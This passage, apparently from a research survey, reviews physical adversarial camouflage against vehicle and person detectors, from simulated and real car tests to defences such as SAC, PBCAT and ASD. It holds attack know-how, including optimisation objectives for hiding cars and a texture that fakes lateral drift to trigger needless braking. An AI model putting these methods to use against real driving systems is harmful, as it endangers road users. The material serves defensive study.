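Most of the transfer results above come from simulated cars. A real car also has gloss, shade and an imperfectly printed surface, any of which can weaken a texture's effect. The tests range from renderings on a blank background to one full-size car outdoors. Every detector still found the full-size car in more than 80% of pictures.

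### Cars on a blank background

Wang and colleagues measured how FCA's effect varies with distance and direction by rendering the car at six distances and six camera elevations, from level with the car to 50 degrees above it. They took a picture every 3 degrees around the car and tested only YOLOv5. The table gives attack success rates over eight directions.

| Distance (no unit given) | Average ASR | ASR in the worst direction |
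|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 90.9% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| 15 | 88.4% | 78.6% |
| 20 | 98.4% | 87.5% |

The recovery beyond distance 10 is odd, since a smaller picture of the car shows less of the pattern. It probably comes from the metric, which counts only cars that YOLOv5 detected in ordinary paint. Each direction has 90 pictures per distance, so some percentages match only one possible fraction. At distance 15, 80.85% must be 38 of 47, 90.2% must be 46 of 51, and 94.92% must be 56 of 59. In those three directions, YOLOv5 had therefore missed between a third and a half of the cars in ordinary paint. By the same reasoning, it detected 86, 90 and 90 of them in three directions at distance 10. The near-perfect score at distance 20 may therefore rest on a small number of cars that YOLOv5 could barely detect even in ordinary paint.

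The test with the car partly hidden has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues ran it only up to distance 10 because the visible part of the car became too small beyond that.

Both tests also use the same renderer that was used to compute the texture. They are decent evidence that the texture works from all sides, but they can't show how well it works in sunlight, with reflections or on a busy street. Neither test includes a random-colour control.

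### Rival textures in Unreal Engine

Suryanto and colleagues tested how well textures work outside the renderer that produced them. They measured YOLOv3's AP@0.5 on images from each method's own pipeline, then applied the same textures to the car in Unreal Engine 4 and measured again. A car in ordinary paint scored 99.57 in the engine. The last column compares the AP lost in the engine with the AP lost in the original pipeline, with both losses measured from 99.57.

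| Texture | AP, own pipeline | AP, Unreal Engine | Share of the effect that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS (some panels) | 88.55 | 96.09 | 32% |
| FCA | 52.05 | 92.28 | 15% |
| DTA | 16.91 | 41.95 | 70% |
| ACTIVE | 1.28 | 7.29 | 94% |

Suryanto and colleagues again attribute the failure of FCA and DAS to reflections on the metallic paint. Suppose two neighbouring spots of paint have brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.6, and half of the light reaching the camera from each spot is reflected sky with a brightness of 0.9. The spots then appear as 0.55 and 0.75, so the difference between them has halved. Neither method's optimisation favoured colours that would remain effective under such reflections.

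A matte finish would have kept more of the contrast, so FCA might have done better on a dull surface.

The problem with DTA is that it applies the pattern as a single tilted sheet during optimisation, which distorts it, whereas the engine wraps the pattern around the bodywork. ACTIVE's triplanar mapping closely matches the engine's wrapping, and ACTIVE keeps almost all of its effect.

The setup favored ACTIVE, because the comparison comes from the ACTIVE paper and ACTIVE's renderer was trained on images from the same engine. ACTIVE also did not run an ordinary car through the older pipelines, so some of FCA's original success may have come from a car that looked badly pasted in rather than from its texture.

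A second group, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), repeated part of the comparison in *R-PGA*. They rendered each texture in CARLA under 4,320 combinations of angle, distance and weather. YOLOv3's AP was 52.5 on ordinary paint, 49.8 on FCA, 34.6 on DTA and 19.3 on ACTIVE. The textures ranked in the same order as before, and FCA again barely lowered the AP of YOLOv3, the detector it was designed to fool. FCA lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 57.1 to 35.1, but it's hard to say why without a random texture for comparison. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, so the matching results are stronger evidence for the ranking of the textures than for the realism of the test.

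### Model cars

Suryanto and colleagues then 3D-printed two 1:10 scale models of the Tesla Model 3, one plain and one wrapped in the ACTIVE texture that had worked best against YOLOv3. They photographed each car 240 times with a phone, in five places, from eight directions, at three distances and two camera angles.

| Detector | AP@0.5, plain model | AP@0.5, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (attacked) | 90.83 | 8.75 |
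| MobileNetV2 | 80.83 | 26.27 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 96.25 | 26.25 |
| YOLOX-L | 96.25 | 40.41 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.00 | 48.75 |

The effect on YOLOv3 was very large, but YOLOv7 kept about half of its AP. This is similar to the simulator result on unfamiliar cars, where ACTIVE left YOLOv7 with an AP of 41.55. Printing the texture and photographing it in daylight weakened the effect surprisingly little.

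A model car is an easier case than a real one, however, because it may lack the gloss of real paint and the clear glass through which a camera sees the seats and steering wheel. FCA barely worked on the simulated metallic car, but it also did well when Wang and colleagues printed it on paper and stuck it to a toy car. The ACTIVE test didn't include a randomly coloured model for comparison either, although random colours had accounted for a good part of the effect on several detectors in simulation.

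### A full-size car

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a real Peugeot 307 saloon in adversarial camouflage for *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint posted on 30 March 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. They knew of no earlier quantitative test of a full-coverage texture on a real vehicle.

They wrapped the car in printed matte film instead of painting it, and chose the film because it reflects little light. That favours the attack, since gloss seems to have made FCA fail in the engine. Other choices worked against the attack. The team had computed the texture on a different car model, with YOLOv3 as the target. To fit it to the Peugeot, they had to adapt it panel by panel, blend the joins and enlarge a design made for a small model, and each of these steps changed the pattern that the optimiser found.

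The team took 394 pictures of the car, with and without the film, from the ground at two distances and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They turned the car to face north, south, east and west so that the light fell on it from different sides. They then ran six detectors with ordinary public weights on the pictures, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Detector | AP@0.5, bare | AP@0.5, camouflaged | Miss rate, bare | Miss rate, camouflaged |
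|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80 | 94.06 | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67 | 95.93 | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 99.04 | 97.21 | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| SSD | 99.50 | 98.50 | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40 | 92.00 | 13.60% | 10.40% |
| RT-DETR | 99.50 | 98.43 | 0.00% | 2.50% |

These effects are far smaller than those in simulation. Camouflage raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 13 percentage points, with progressively smaller increases for newer YOLO versions, and two detectors missed fewer cars with camouflage than without it. Across the six detectors, the miss rate rose by an average of 3.3 points. If about half the pictures showed camouflaged cars, the change amounts to about 26 pictures for YOLOv5, which is hard to attribute to chance, but only about six for YOLO11.

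The two sets of pictures were taken about a week apart, while the film was being produced, and the weather and camera positions can't have matched exactly. Di and colleagues give this as one reason for the lower miss rates on SSD and Faster R-CNN. If these differences can lower a miss rate by three points, they could also explain the three-point rises on YOLO11 and RT-DETR that seemed to come from the camouflage. A wrap in random colours, photographed on the same days, would have been a useful control.

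When the detectors failed, they either reported nothing or gave the car a label such as "vase" or "suitcase". Some failed attacks still lowered the detector's confidence, in one example from 0.90 to 0.74, but the car would still be detected at a threshold of 0.25.

Di and colleagues also compare the real car with a simulation and a scale model. The table gives miss rates before and after camouflage.

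| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% → 59.50% | 31.56% → 19.84% | 3.87% → 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% → 63.20% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 4.66% → 10.50% |
| RT-DETR | 13.09% → 63.27% | 32.78% → 62.78% | 0.00% → 2.50% |

The preprint reports that the attack lost roughly 60% of its effect between simulation and the real car, but that figure is for YOLOv5, the detector on which it weakened least. The added misses shrank by 83% on YOLOv8 and by 95% on RT-DETR. The preprint also describes a steady decline from simulation to model car to real car, but YOLOv5 doesn't fit that pattern because it missed fewer model cars with camouflage than without.

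Not all of this loss comes from the texture. YOLOv5 missed 29% of ordinary cars in simulation but only 4% of real ordinary cars, so the simulated pictures must have been much harder. A texture can more easily hide a car that the detector barely detects. Measuring the loss properly would require photographing the real car at the simulation's distances and angles.

In 200 further pictures taken between late afternoon and dusk, YOLOv5's miss rate on the camouflaged car was 7.6%, less than half the daytime figure. Di and colleagues conclude that dim light hides the detail of the pattern and leaves the detector with the car's outline. That is plausible, but they took no evening pictures of the bare car. Faster R-CNN and SSD missed almost no camouflaged cars in the evening, though they missed about 14% of bare cars by day, so cars may have been easier to detect in the evening pictures.

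They also took 26 pictures from a drone, and reported labels such as "snowboard", "cell phone" and "bottle" but no rates. The texture may work best from straight above, where the roof fills most of the view and no wheels are visible to help identify the car. But the detectors were trained on COCO's everyday photographs, which rarely show cars from overhead, so they might also mislabel a car without the texture from that angle.

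### R-PGA and the hardest conditions

If crude rendering is a large part of the problem, an attacker could build the simulation from photographs of the actual car. R-PGA, by Lou and colleagues, does this with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. The software projects the ellipsoids onto the image, blends them where they overlap, and adjusts them until the result matches the photographs. Every step in this process is differentiable, as the attack requires.

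Ordinary splatting reproduces highlights by letting each ellipsoid change colour with the viewing direction. An optimiser can therefore give the same door one pattern when the camera is in front and another when it is behind, which paint cannot do. Lou and colleagues encountered this problem in their previous method, PGA.

R-PGA instead stores the surface's properties separately from the light. Each ellipsoid has a base colour (albedo), a roughness, a value for how metallic it is, and a surface normal *n*. The renderer then works out how much light leaves the surface towards the camera:

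$$L_o=\int_{\Omega} f_r\,L_i\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

The equation adds up the light *Lᵢ* arriving from every direction *ωᵢ* above the surface. It weights each contribution by *f_r*, how the material reflects light towards the camera, and by how squarely the light strikes the surface. The attack changes only the base colour, which is the same from every viewing angle. Lou and colleagues can therefore place the car under a new sky during optimisation, and a second network repaints the background to match.

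The other change concerns the shared objective's averaging over viewpoints, which can hide complete failures from a few angles. Lou and colleagues mapped the failures of three earlier attacks and found that they occurred at much the same viewpoints regardless of the texture. They attribute this to the car's shape and the parts the texture doesn't cover.

To concentrate on these conditions, they divide the possible angles, distances and lighting into bins and keep a running difficulty score *sᵢ* for each bin. After each attempt, the new score is half the old score plus half the current loss. The software then draws its next training conditions with probability

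$$P(i)=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

so harder conditions come up more often. All scores start at 10, far above any likely loss, which makes the software try every bin early on. Lou and colleagues show that this kind of sampling minimises

$$J=\tau\log\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$$

a smooth stand-in for the largest loss. (Strictly, this holds when the scores equal the current losses, while R-PGA uses running averages.)

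In practice, this method is closer to a weighted average than to a true worst-case attack. Lou and colleagues set *τ* to 1, and the loss for one picture is a confidence between 0 and 1. If two conditions have losses of 0.1 and 0.9, the harder one comes up *e*^0.8, or about 2.2, times as often as the easier one. *J* is 1.27 for this pair and 1.19 for a pair with losses of 0.5 each, so the method favours an even result only mildly.

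In simulation, R-PGA lowered AP to an average of 6.8 across six detectors, compared with 61.3 for ordinary paint and 13.3 for the best rival, the extended version of RAUCA. R-PGA's average rose to 12.6 without relighting, to 10.7 without the matching background, and to 9.7 when uniform sampling replaced the focus on hard conditions. Relighting therefore contributed about twice as much as that focus. To be fair to the older methods, Lou and colleagues rebuilt the car from CARLA images, so the comparison doesn't test the advantage of working from real photographs.

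The physical test used a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 and about 1,200 pictures per texture, evaluated only with YOLOv3, the detector under attack. GCAC and GRAC are two earlier methods from the same group. All values are AP@0.5 in per cent.

| Texture | Simulation | Model, strong light | Model, normal light | Model, low light | Model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 52.51 | 90.91 | 91.34 | 91.69 | 91.31 |
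| DTA | 34.62 | 78.72 | 80.35 | 90.74 | 83.27 |
| GRAC | 15.15 | 61.44 | 45.02 | 81.63 | 62.70 |
| GCAC | 12.07 | 63.54 | 23.45 | 81.51 | 56.17 |
| Extended RAUCA | 11.21 | 36.11 | 22.12 | 45.34 | 34.52 |
| ACTIVE | 19.34 | 34.66 | 24.25 | 39.58 | 32.83 |
| R-PGA | 2.27 | 30.34 | 18.49 | 36.37 | 28.40 |

Lou and colleagues report that R-PGA beat the best rival by 6.12 points, but the rival they used was the extended RAUCA. ACTIVE did slightly better than the extended RAUCA, and R-PGA beat it by only 4.43 points. In simulation, R-PGA had led ACTIVE by 17 points.

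The rankings changed considerably between the two tests. ACTIVE came fifth of these six attacks in simulation but second on the model. GCAC beat ACTIVE in simulation and in normal light, but lost nearly all its effect in dim light. A lead of a few points in simulation is evidently a poor guide to which texture will work on an object. The table is also better evidence than the Peugeot's evening pictures that low light weakens these attacks, because the plain model scored about the same in all three kinds of light. R-PGA's results still vary by 18 points with the light, slightly more than ACTIVE's 15.

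The effect is also weaker on newer detectors in simulation. GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector, scored 93.9 with ordinary paint and 67.5 with the R-PGA texture. DINO, the other large model in the test, dropped from 89.9 to 74.2. R-PGA lowered both models' scores more than any other texture tested, but the rest of that comparison is unreliable because its YOLOv3 scores for DTA and ACTIVE are swapped relative to the paper's main results.

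### From missed frames to missed braking

All of these tests measure detection one image at a time. A driverless car runs its detector on a stream of images and passes the detections to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame and predicts where an object should be when the detector briefly loses it. Planning software then decides whether to brake, so a texture can fool the detector in many frames without changing what the car does.

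Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much of the effect survives for patches on STOP signs. They printed full-size signs with published attacks and filmed them along a lane from 45 m down to 4 m. From the footage, they calculated how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a sign and deleted detections of the sign to match those rates, while the tracking, planning and control software ran normally.

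The car stopped properly in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, under all five combinations of attack and detector. At 30 mph it needed about 15 m to brake. Under one of the attacks on YOLOv3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 m, so the tracker was already tracking the sign in time for the car to brake.

The paper contrasts this with a success rate of up to 71.2% on the detector alone, which exaggerates the gap. The 71.2% is YOLOv2's average miss rate over the nine ranges, but YOLOv2 found no signs at all beyond 20 m, so its average miss rate was already 66.4% for a sign with no patch. The attack added about five percentage points, so part of the system's apparent resilience comes from the attack being weak.

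The simulation may also have made the car's task too easy, because it deleted detections at random. At 30 mph a car covers 5 m in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames per second. If each frame has an independent 60% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all seven is under 3%. A real texture seen from an angle where it works well is likely to fool the detector several frames in a row, and a tracker handles that much less well than scattered misses.

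Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which can be added to existing attacks and accounts for the car's braking and the sign's apparent size at each distance. It raised the violation rate by around 70%, which must mean percentage points because the rate started at zero. The earlier attacks failed partly because they were also optimized for distances that don't matter, which an attacker can correct.

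It is uncertain how much of the STOP-sign result applies to a textured car. Only a camera can read a STOP sign, but radar or lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) can register a large solid object like a car largely regardless of its colours. A vehicle that has these sensors, rather than cameras alone, may still detect the car when its camera-based detector misses it, and the STOP-sign test didn't include this backup. A car is also bigger than a sign, so the detector usually has more frames in which to find it before the vehicle must brake.

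Hiding is not the only way to cause an accident, though. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, computed a fixed texture that leaves the car detected but makes it seem to drift sideways into another vehicle's path. As the other vehicle passes, it sees the texture from a changing angle, and each angle pushes the estimated position a little further. Let *d_k* be the false displacement in frame *k* and *s* the intended step from one frame to the next. Over three frames, the attack looks for the texture that maximises

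$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} d_k-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{2}\big(d_{k+1}-d_k-s\big)^2$$

The first sum rewards a large displacement, and the second penalises uneven steps. With *s* set to 0.5 m, successive displacements of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m incur no penalty in the second sum, and a tracker would register them as a car steadily cutting in. Another term keeps the box's size, direction and confidence close to their true values, so a test that counted missed cars would score this attack as a complete failure.

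Ju and colleagues put the texture on cars in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and ran the results through two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. The planner braked hard for no reason in up to 87.5% of cases. Tracking protects a car against scattered missed detections, but it passed this consistent error on to the planner.

That figure comes from 220 scenes that Ju and colleagues selected, in which the textured car was ahead, close to the other vehicle's path and visible from changing angles, so it doesn't measure the risk of meeting such a car on the road. The system used only cameras, and the test used recorded footage, which doesn't change when the planner brakes. They say that the attacker needs no knowledge of the planning software, but they chose the direction and size of the drift by measuring how badly each option disturbed a planner. An attacker could presumably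 use a different planner for this step, though the attack would be less effective if the real one behaved differently.

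## Which defences still apply when there is no patch to find?

Most defences against adversarial patterns were designed for patches. They assume that the attacker controls a small part of the picture and that the rest can be trusted. Some find that part and remove it, while others prove that nothing the attacker puts there can change the result. A texture over a whole car or outfit leaves much less of the picture to trust. In tests on clothing, most patch defences did badly against such textures, though not always for the expected reason. Retraining the detector on attacked images has held up best.

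### Finding the patch and removing it

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a defence for image classifiers. A patch that works in any scene has to outweigh whatever else is in the picture, and the defence tests for this. It finds the region that most influenced the classifier's label, cuts it out and pastes it onto a set of clean test images. If many of those images then get the same label, the region is probably an attack. A large region can also change labels by covering things up, so the software repeats the test with noise in place of the region's contents. If the region is an attack, it should change many labels, while the noise should leave the classifier fairly confident.

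SentiNet caught 96.22% of attacks on average and passed 95.36% of clean images. The attacks included adversarial patches and two kinds of tampering with the network. Chou and colleagues also tried seven attacks aimed at SentiNet's components.

SentiNet's comparison with noise works only when the region is small. A texture the size of a person and the noise would each cover most of the object in each test image, so the two results would look alike. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that large regions cause this confusion. Judging from its design, SentiNet would also have trouble with attacks that hide objects, because it starts from the label that the attack produced, and a hidden car produces no label.

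Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete* (SAC), defend detectors. They train a segmentation network to mark suspicious pixels, using 55,000 attacked images per dataset, all with patches 100 pixels square. They then train it further on patches computed to fool the segmentation network itself. An attacker may still get it to miss part of a patch, so a completion step fills the gaps. For every possible square *M_s* of side *s*, the software counts the pixels *d_H* on which the square and the marked area *M̂* disagree, and blacks out the entire square if

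$$\frac{d_H(\hat{M},M_s)}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

For example, if the patch is a 100-pixel square and *γ* is 0.2, the network could get 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels wrong and the software would still remove the whole patch. On COCO photographs with patches of this size, SAC raised mAP from 14.4% to 45.0%, close to the 49.0% on clean images. Liu, Levine and colleagues tested both attackers who knew about the defence and attackers who didn't.

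SAC's guarantee depends on a list of possible patches, which on COCO are squares with sides of 25 to 125 pixels. The bodywork of a nearby car is larger than that and isn't square. SAC can also keep the segmentation network's raw mask, so it may still find a large texture, but without a guarantee of finding all of it. Even a complete mask might not help, because if the software blacks out the bodywork, the detector has to recognise a car from a dark silhouette, some glass and the wheels. The mask could still trigger an alarm, much as Van Etten's patches revealed the vehicles under them.

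### Proofs with a size limit

Certified defences replace the search with a proof. PatchGuard, which protects classifiers, uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small window of the image. If the windows are *r* pixels wide and *t* pixels apart, a patch *p* pixels wide can affect at most

$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{t}\right\rceil$$

features in each direction. Suppose the network has 26 × 26 features, with *r* = 17 and *t* = 8. A 32-pixel patch then reaches at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 features, or 5%. If the remaining features settle the answer wherever the patch might be, no patch of that size can change it. A texture 150 pixels wide reaches up to 21 × 21 = 441 features, or 65%, and the few that remain will rarely be enough. The proof is still valid, but it no longer covers the attack.

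DetectorGuard applies a guarantee of this kind to hidden objects. As Liu, Levine and colleagues describe it, the software looks for signs of an object that match no box in the detector's output, and raises an alert instead of restoring the missing box. This suits a hiding attack well, but the guarantee depends on signs that the attacker can't alter. On a fully textured car, those would have to come from the glass, tyres and other bare parts. This too is an inference, since the clothing tests below include no certified patch defence.

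### What happened when the pattern grew

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, found that enlarging a patch defeated a defence called FNC only when the patch was also optimised against it. FNC caps unusually strong responses inside the detector and makes no assumption about the size of the patch. The team enlarged the patch by Thys and colleagues until its sides were 1.5 times as long, without giving the optimiser any more pixels to set. At the original size, Faster R-CNN's AP was at least 53% with FNC and 37% without it. At the largest size, a patch optimised against FNC wiped out this benefit. When the patch was optimised on the undefended detector instead, AP stayed above 60% as the patch grew.

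*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared many defences against full clothing textures, with the attacker adapting to each one. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 in per cent, so a higher value now means a better defence. Jedi looks for regions with unusually irregular pixels and paints them over, and NAPGuard uses a second detector trained to find patches.

| Defence | Patch by Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
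|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| FNC | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial training, faint noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

SAC, Jedi, NAPGuard and FNC all help against the patch and are practically useless against the clothes. (Coverage isn't the only difference between the columns, because the patch results come from photographs and the others from rendered people.)

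Some of the same defences do much better against clothes that were not designed to beat them. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on video frames of people wearing real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, whose patterns had been computed against an undefended Faster R-CNN. Without a defence, AP was 0.23% for AdvTexture and 5.94% for AdvCaT. Jedi raised these to 80.36% and 92.85%. SAC raised AP to 60.80% for AdvTexture but left it unchanged for AdvCaT.

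Removing an adversarial texture from an image doesn't always remove the person wearing it. Clothes leave the head and hands bare, and a removal method may take out enough of the pattern to break the attack while leaving part of the person's outline. It is unknown whether a car covered in such a texture could still be detected after the same removal.

SAC seems able to fail in two opposite ways. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' digital test, it lowered AP from 88.52% to 48.46% on people in harmless random colours. They don't explain the drop, but it would fit with SAC blacking out busy clothing and causing the detector to miss the wearer. When they filmed people in four printed outfits, SAC's results were identical to those of the undefended detector, as if it had removed nothing that affected detection.

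One of those outfits, a shirt and trousers, was meant to defeat many defences at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues optimised its texture against three versions of Faster R-CNN (undefended, protected by FNC, and adversarially trained) and filmed two people wearing it as they turned in front of a camera. The attack succeeded in 96.09% of frames with no defence and in 64.84% to 98.44% with each of nine defences, seven of which were not used in the optimisation. A frame counted as a success if no confident "person" box had an IoU above 0.5, so the detector probably still drew a badly placed box in some of these frames, as with AdvTexture. They also did not test a randomly coloured outfit for comparison.

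### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to locate the pattern. It changes the detector's weights *θ* so that the detector copes with the worst change *δ* an attacker could make within some limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a training image, *y* its correct boxes and labels, and *L* the detector's error. The inner step searches for a harmful change, and the outer step corrects the detector. Choosing which changes to train on is difficult.

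Adversarial training usually uses faint noise over the whole image, with no pixel changing by more than, say, 4/255 of the brightness range. An attacker can't wear this noise, but training on it gave the second-best result in the table, ahead of every method designed for patches.

Training on large, strong patterns made the detector less robust in tests by Li, Zhu and colleagues. When they doubled the side length of the training patches, AP against AdvTexture fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. They suspect that a large pattern destroys so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from.

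*PBCAT* combines small, strong patches with faint noise across the whole training image. Each object in the image has a 50% chance of getting a patch.

1. It picks a random position inside the object's box and places a square there, with sides about 28% of the box's diagonal.
2. It divides the square into 64 smaller squares.
3. It keeps the half of them where changing the pixels would affect the detector's error most, and drops the rest.
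4. It alters the pixels there by up to 64/255, and those of the whole image by up to 4/255.

No full-surface texture appears in training, so AdvTexture and AdvCaT test whether the protection carries over. Li, Zhu and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method left out:

| Training attack | Patch by Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
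| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected small squares and faint noise | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing. Patches with noise did worse on both textures than the detector trained only on noise in the earlier table, so the patches became useful there only once the software selected the vulnerable parts. (The full method's AP against AdvTexture is 60.2% in the main comparison and 63.3% here, without explanation.)

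The result against AdvTexture also depends on the settings. It dropped to 14.2% when the software chose the small squares at random, and to 19.0% when it kept the top 70% instead of the top half. Li, Zhu and colleagues report these trials on the same textures as the final test. The textures were new to the detector, but they may have influenced the choice of settings, and a different texture might do more damage.

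PBCAT lowered AP on ordinary photographs of people only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%, and raised it on rendered people without an attack from 86.4% to 92.5%. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the noise-only method. The protection varies by detector. FCOS had an AP of 55.1% against AdvTexture and 26.0% against AdvCaT, while the transformer-based DN-DETR had 16.8% and 56.8%. PBCAT has not been tried on YOLO detectors, which most attacks in this field target, because no adversarially pre-trained version of their core network was available.

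### Blurring strong patterns first

Zhang, Chang and colleagues return to looking for suspicious regions, but pair the search with an adversarially trained detector. Their method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), measures local contrast with a wavelet transform. For a block of four pixels with brightnesses *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, the difference between left and right is

$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c)$$

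and similar formulas compare top with bottom and one diagonal with the other. The software combines the three, repeats the calculation at coarser scales, and blurs areas where the result exceeds a threshold. At the finest scale the threshold is 0.17. Vertical stripes with brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.4, so the software blurs them, while stripes of 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.1 and pass.

An attacker who knows ASD's threshold can evade it with a low-contrast pattern. Such a patch cut AP to 58.78% when ASD protected an ordinary detector. With the adversarially trained detector, AP was 92.71%, because that detector had learned to withstand weak patterns. Combining the two defends against both the strong patterns that ASD catches and the weak ones it misses.

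ASD can also remove the object itself. At coarse scales, a small person's outline can look like a suspicious pattern, and Zhang, Chang and colleagues warn that the software might then mask the whole person. To avoid this, they run the detector on four versions of the picture, one of them unblurred, and merge the resulting boxes.

The combination reached an AP of 70.08% on AdvTexture and 54.64% on AdvCaT against attackers who adapted to it, compared with 29.08% and 39.59% for the adversarially trained detector alone. AdvCaT probably does more damage to the combination because its few camouflage colours limit its contrast. The four passes take 56.8 milliseconds per image instead of 22.5. Zhang, Chang and colleagues also report that mAP on clean COCO images, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell from 0.374 to 0.349.

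The ASD paper's comparison leaves out PBCAT, although four of the five authors worked on both. The two papers report nearly the same AP for an undefended detector under each attack, so an indirect comparison is reasonable. ASD's AP is about ten points higher than PBCAT's on AdvTexture and about two points lower on AdvCaT. Running ASD in front of a detector trained with PBCAT seems the obvious next experiment.

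These results depend on what the attacker knows. A detector adversarially trained on faint noise reached APs of 99.01% and 100% on videos of clothing designed to fool an undefended detector. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' filmed test, a similarly trained detector missed the wearer in 5.47% of frames when the clothes targeted the undefended version, but in 76.56% when they targeted the trained detector itself. Independent tests would help, since Xiaolin Hu worked on all three defence studies and both textures.

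### Cars, and what paint can't change

These clothing results don't show how well a defended detector would find a textured car. Zhou and colleagues suggest training vehicle detectors on their RAUCA camouflage, but their experiments measure only the attack. The closest evidence comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues, who put patches on all 80 object categories in COCO, including cars. Against these patches, average AP was 18.4% for an ordinary detector, 30.7% after training on noise and 37.8% with PBCAT. The patches covered only 1% to 5% of each object's box. Choosing a detector that resisted most attacks in PADetBench takes less work, but those attacks weren't adapted to the detectors.

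Shape, motion and distance are appealing cues for a defence because paint doesn't alter them. None of the defences above uses them, so the relevant measurements come from studies of attacks. The overhead detectors that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested already depended on outline, yet textures alone defeated them. A defence based on shape would have to make the detector rely on it far more.

Tracking motion gives some protection because a tracker can bridge scattered missed frames, but it doesn't protect against a steady false drift like the one that Ju and colleagues' texture produced. A fixed surveillance camera could flag anything that moves, whatever its colours, but shadows and trees would cause false alarms. This suggestion has not been tested on adversarial clothing.

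An adversarial texture can weaken a check based on depth estimated from a single camera image, because the texture is also part of the depth network's input. Liu and colleagues computed a texture jointly against detectors and a depth network. It shifted a car's estimated depth about seven times as much as their texture computed against detectors alone, and it still hid the car. An attacker who expects a depth check can therefore target both the detector and the depth network.

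Lidar and radar remain the most promising of these options for vehicles, but how much they help depends on the software that combines the sensors. If the software discards an object that lidar or radar detects but the camera system fails to label, the texture still works. Testing this would require driving a vehicle with the complete system towards a textured car and recording whether it brakes.
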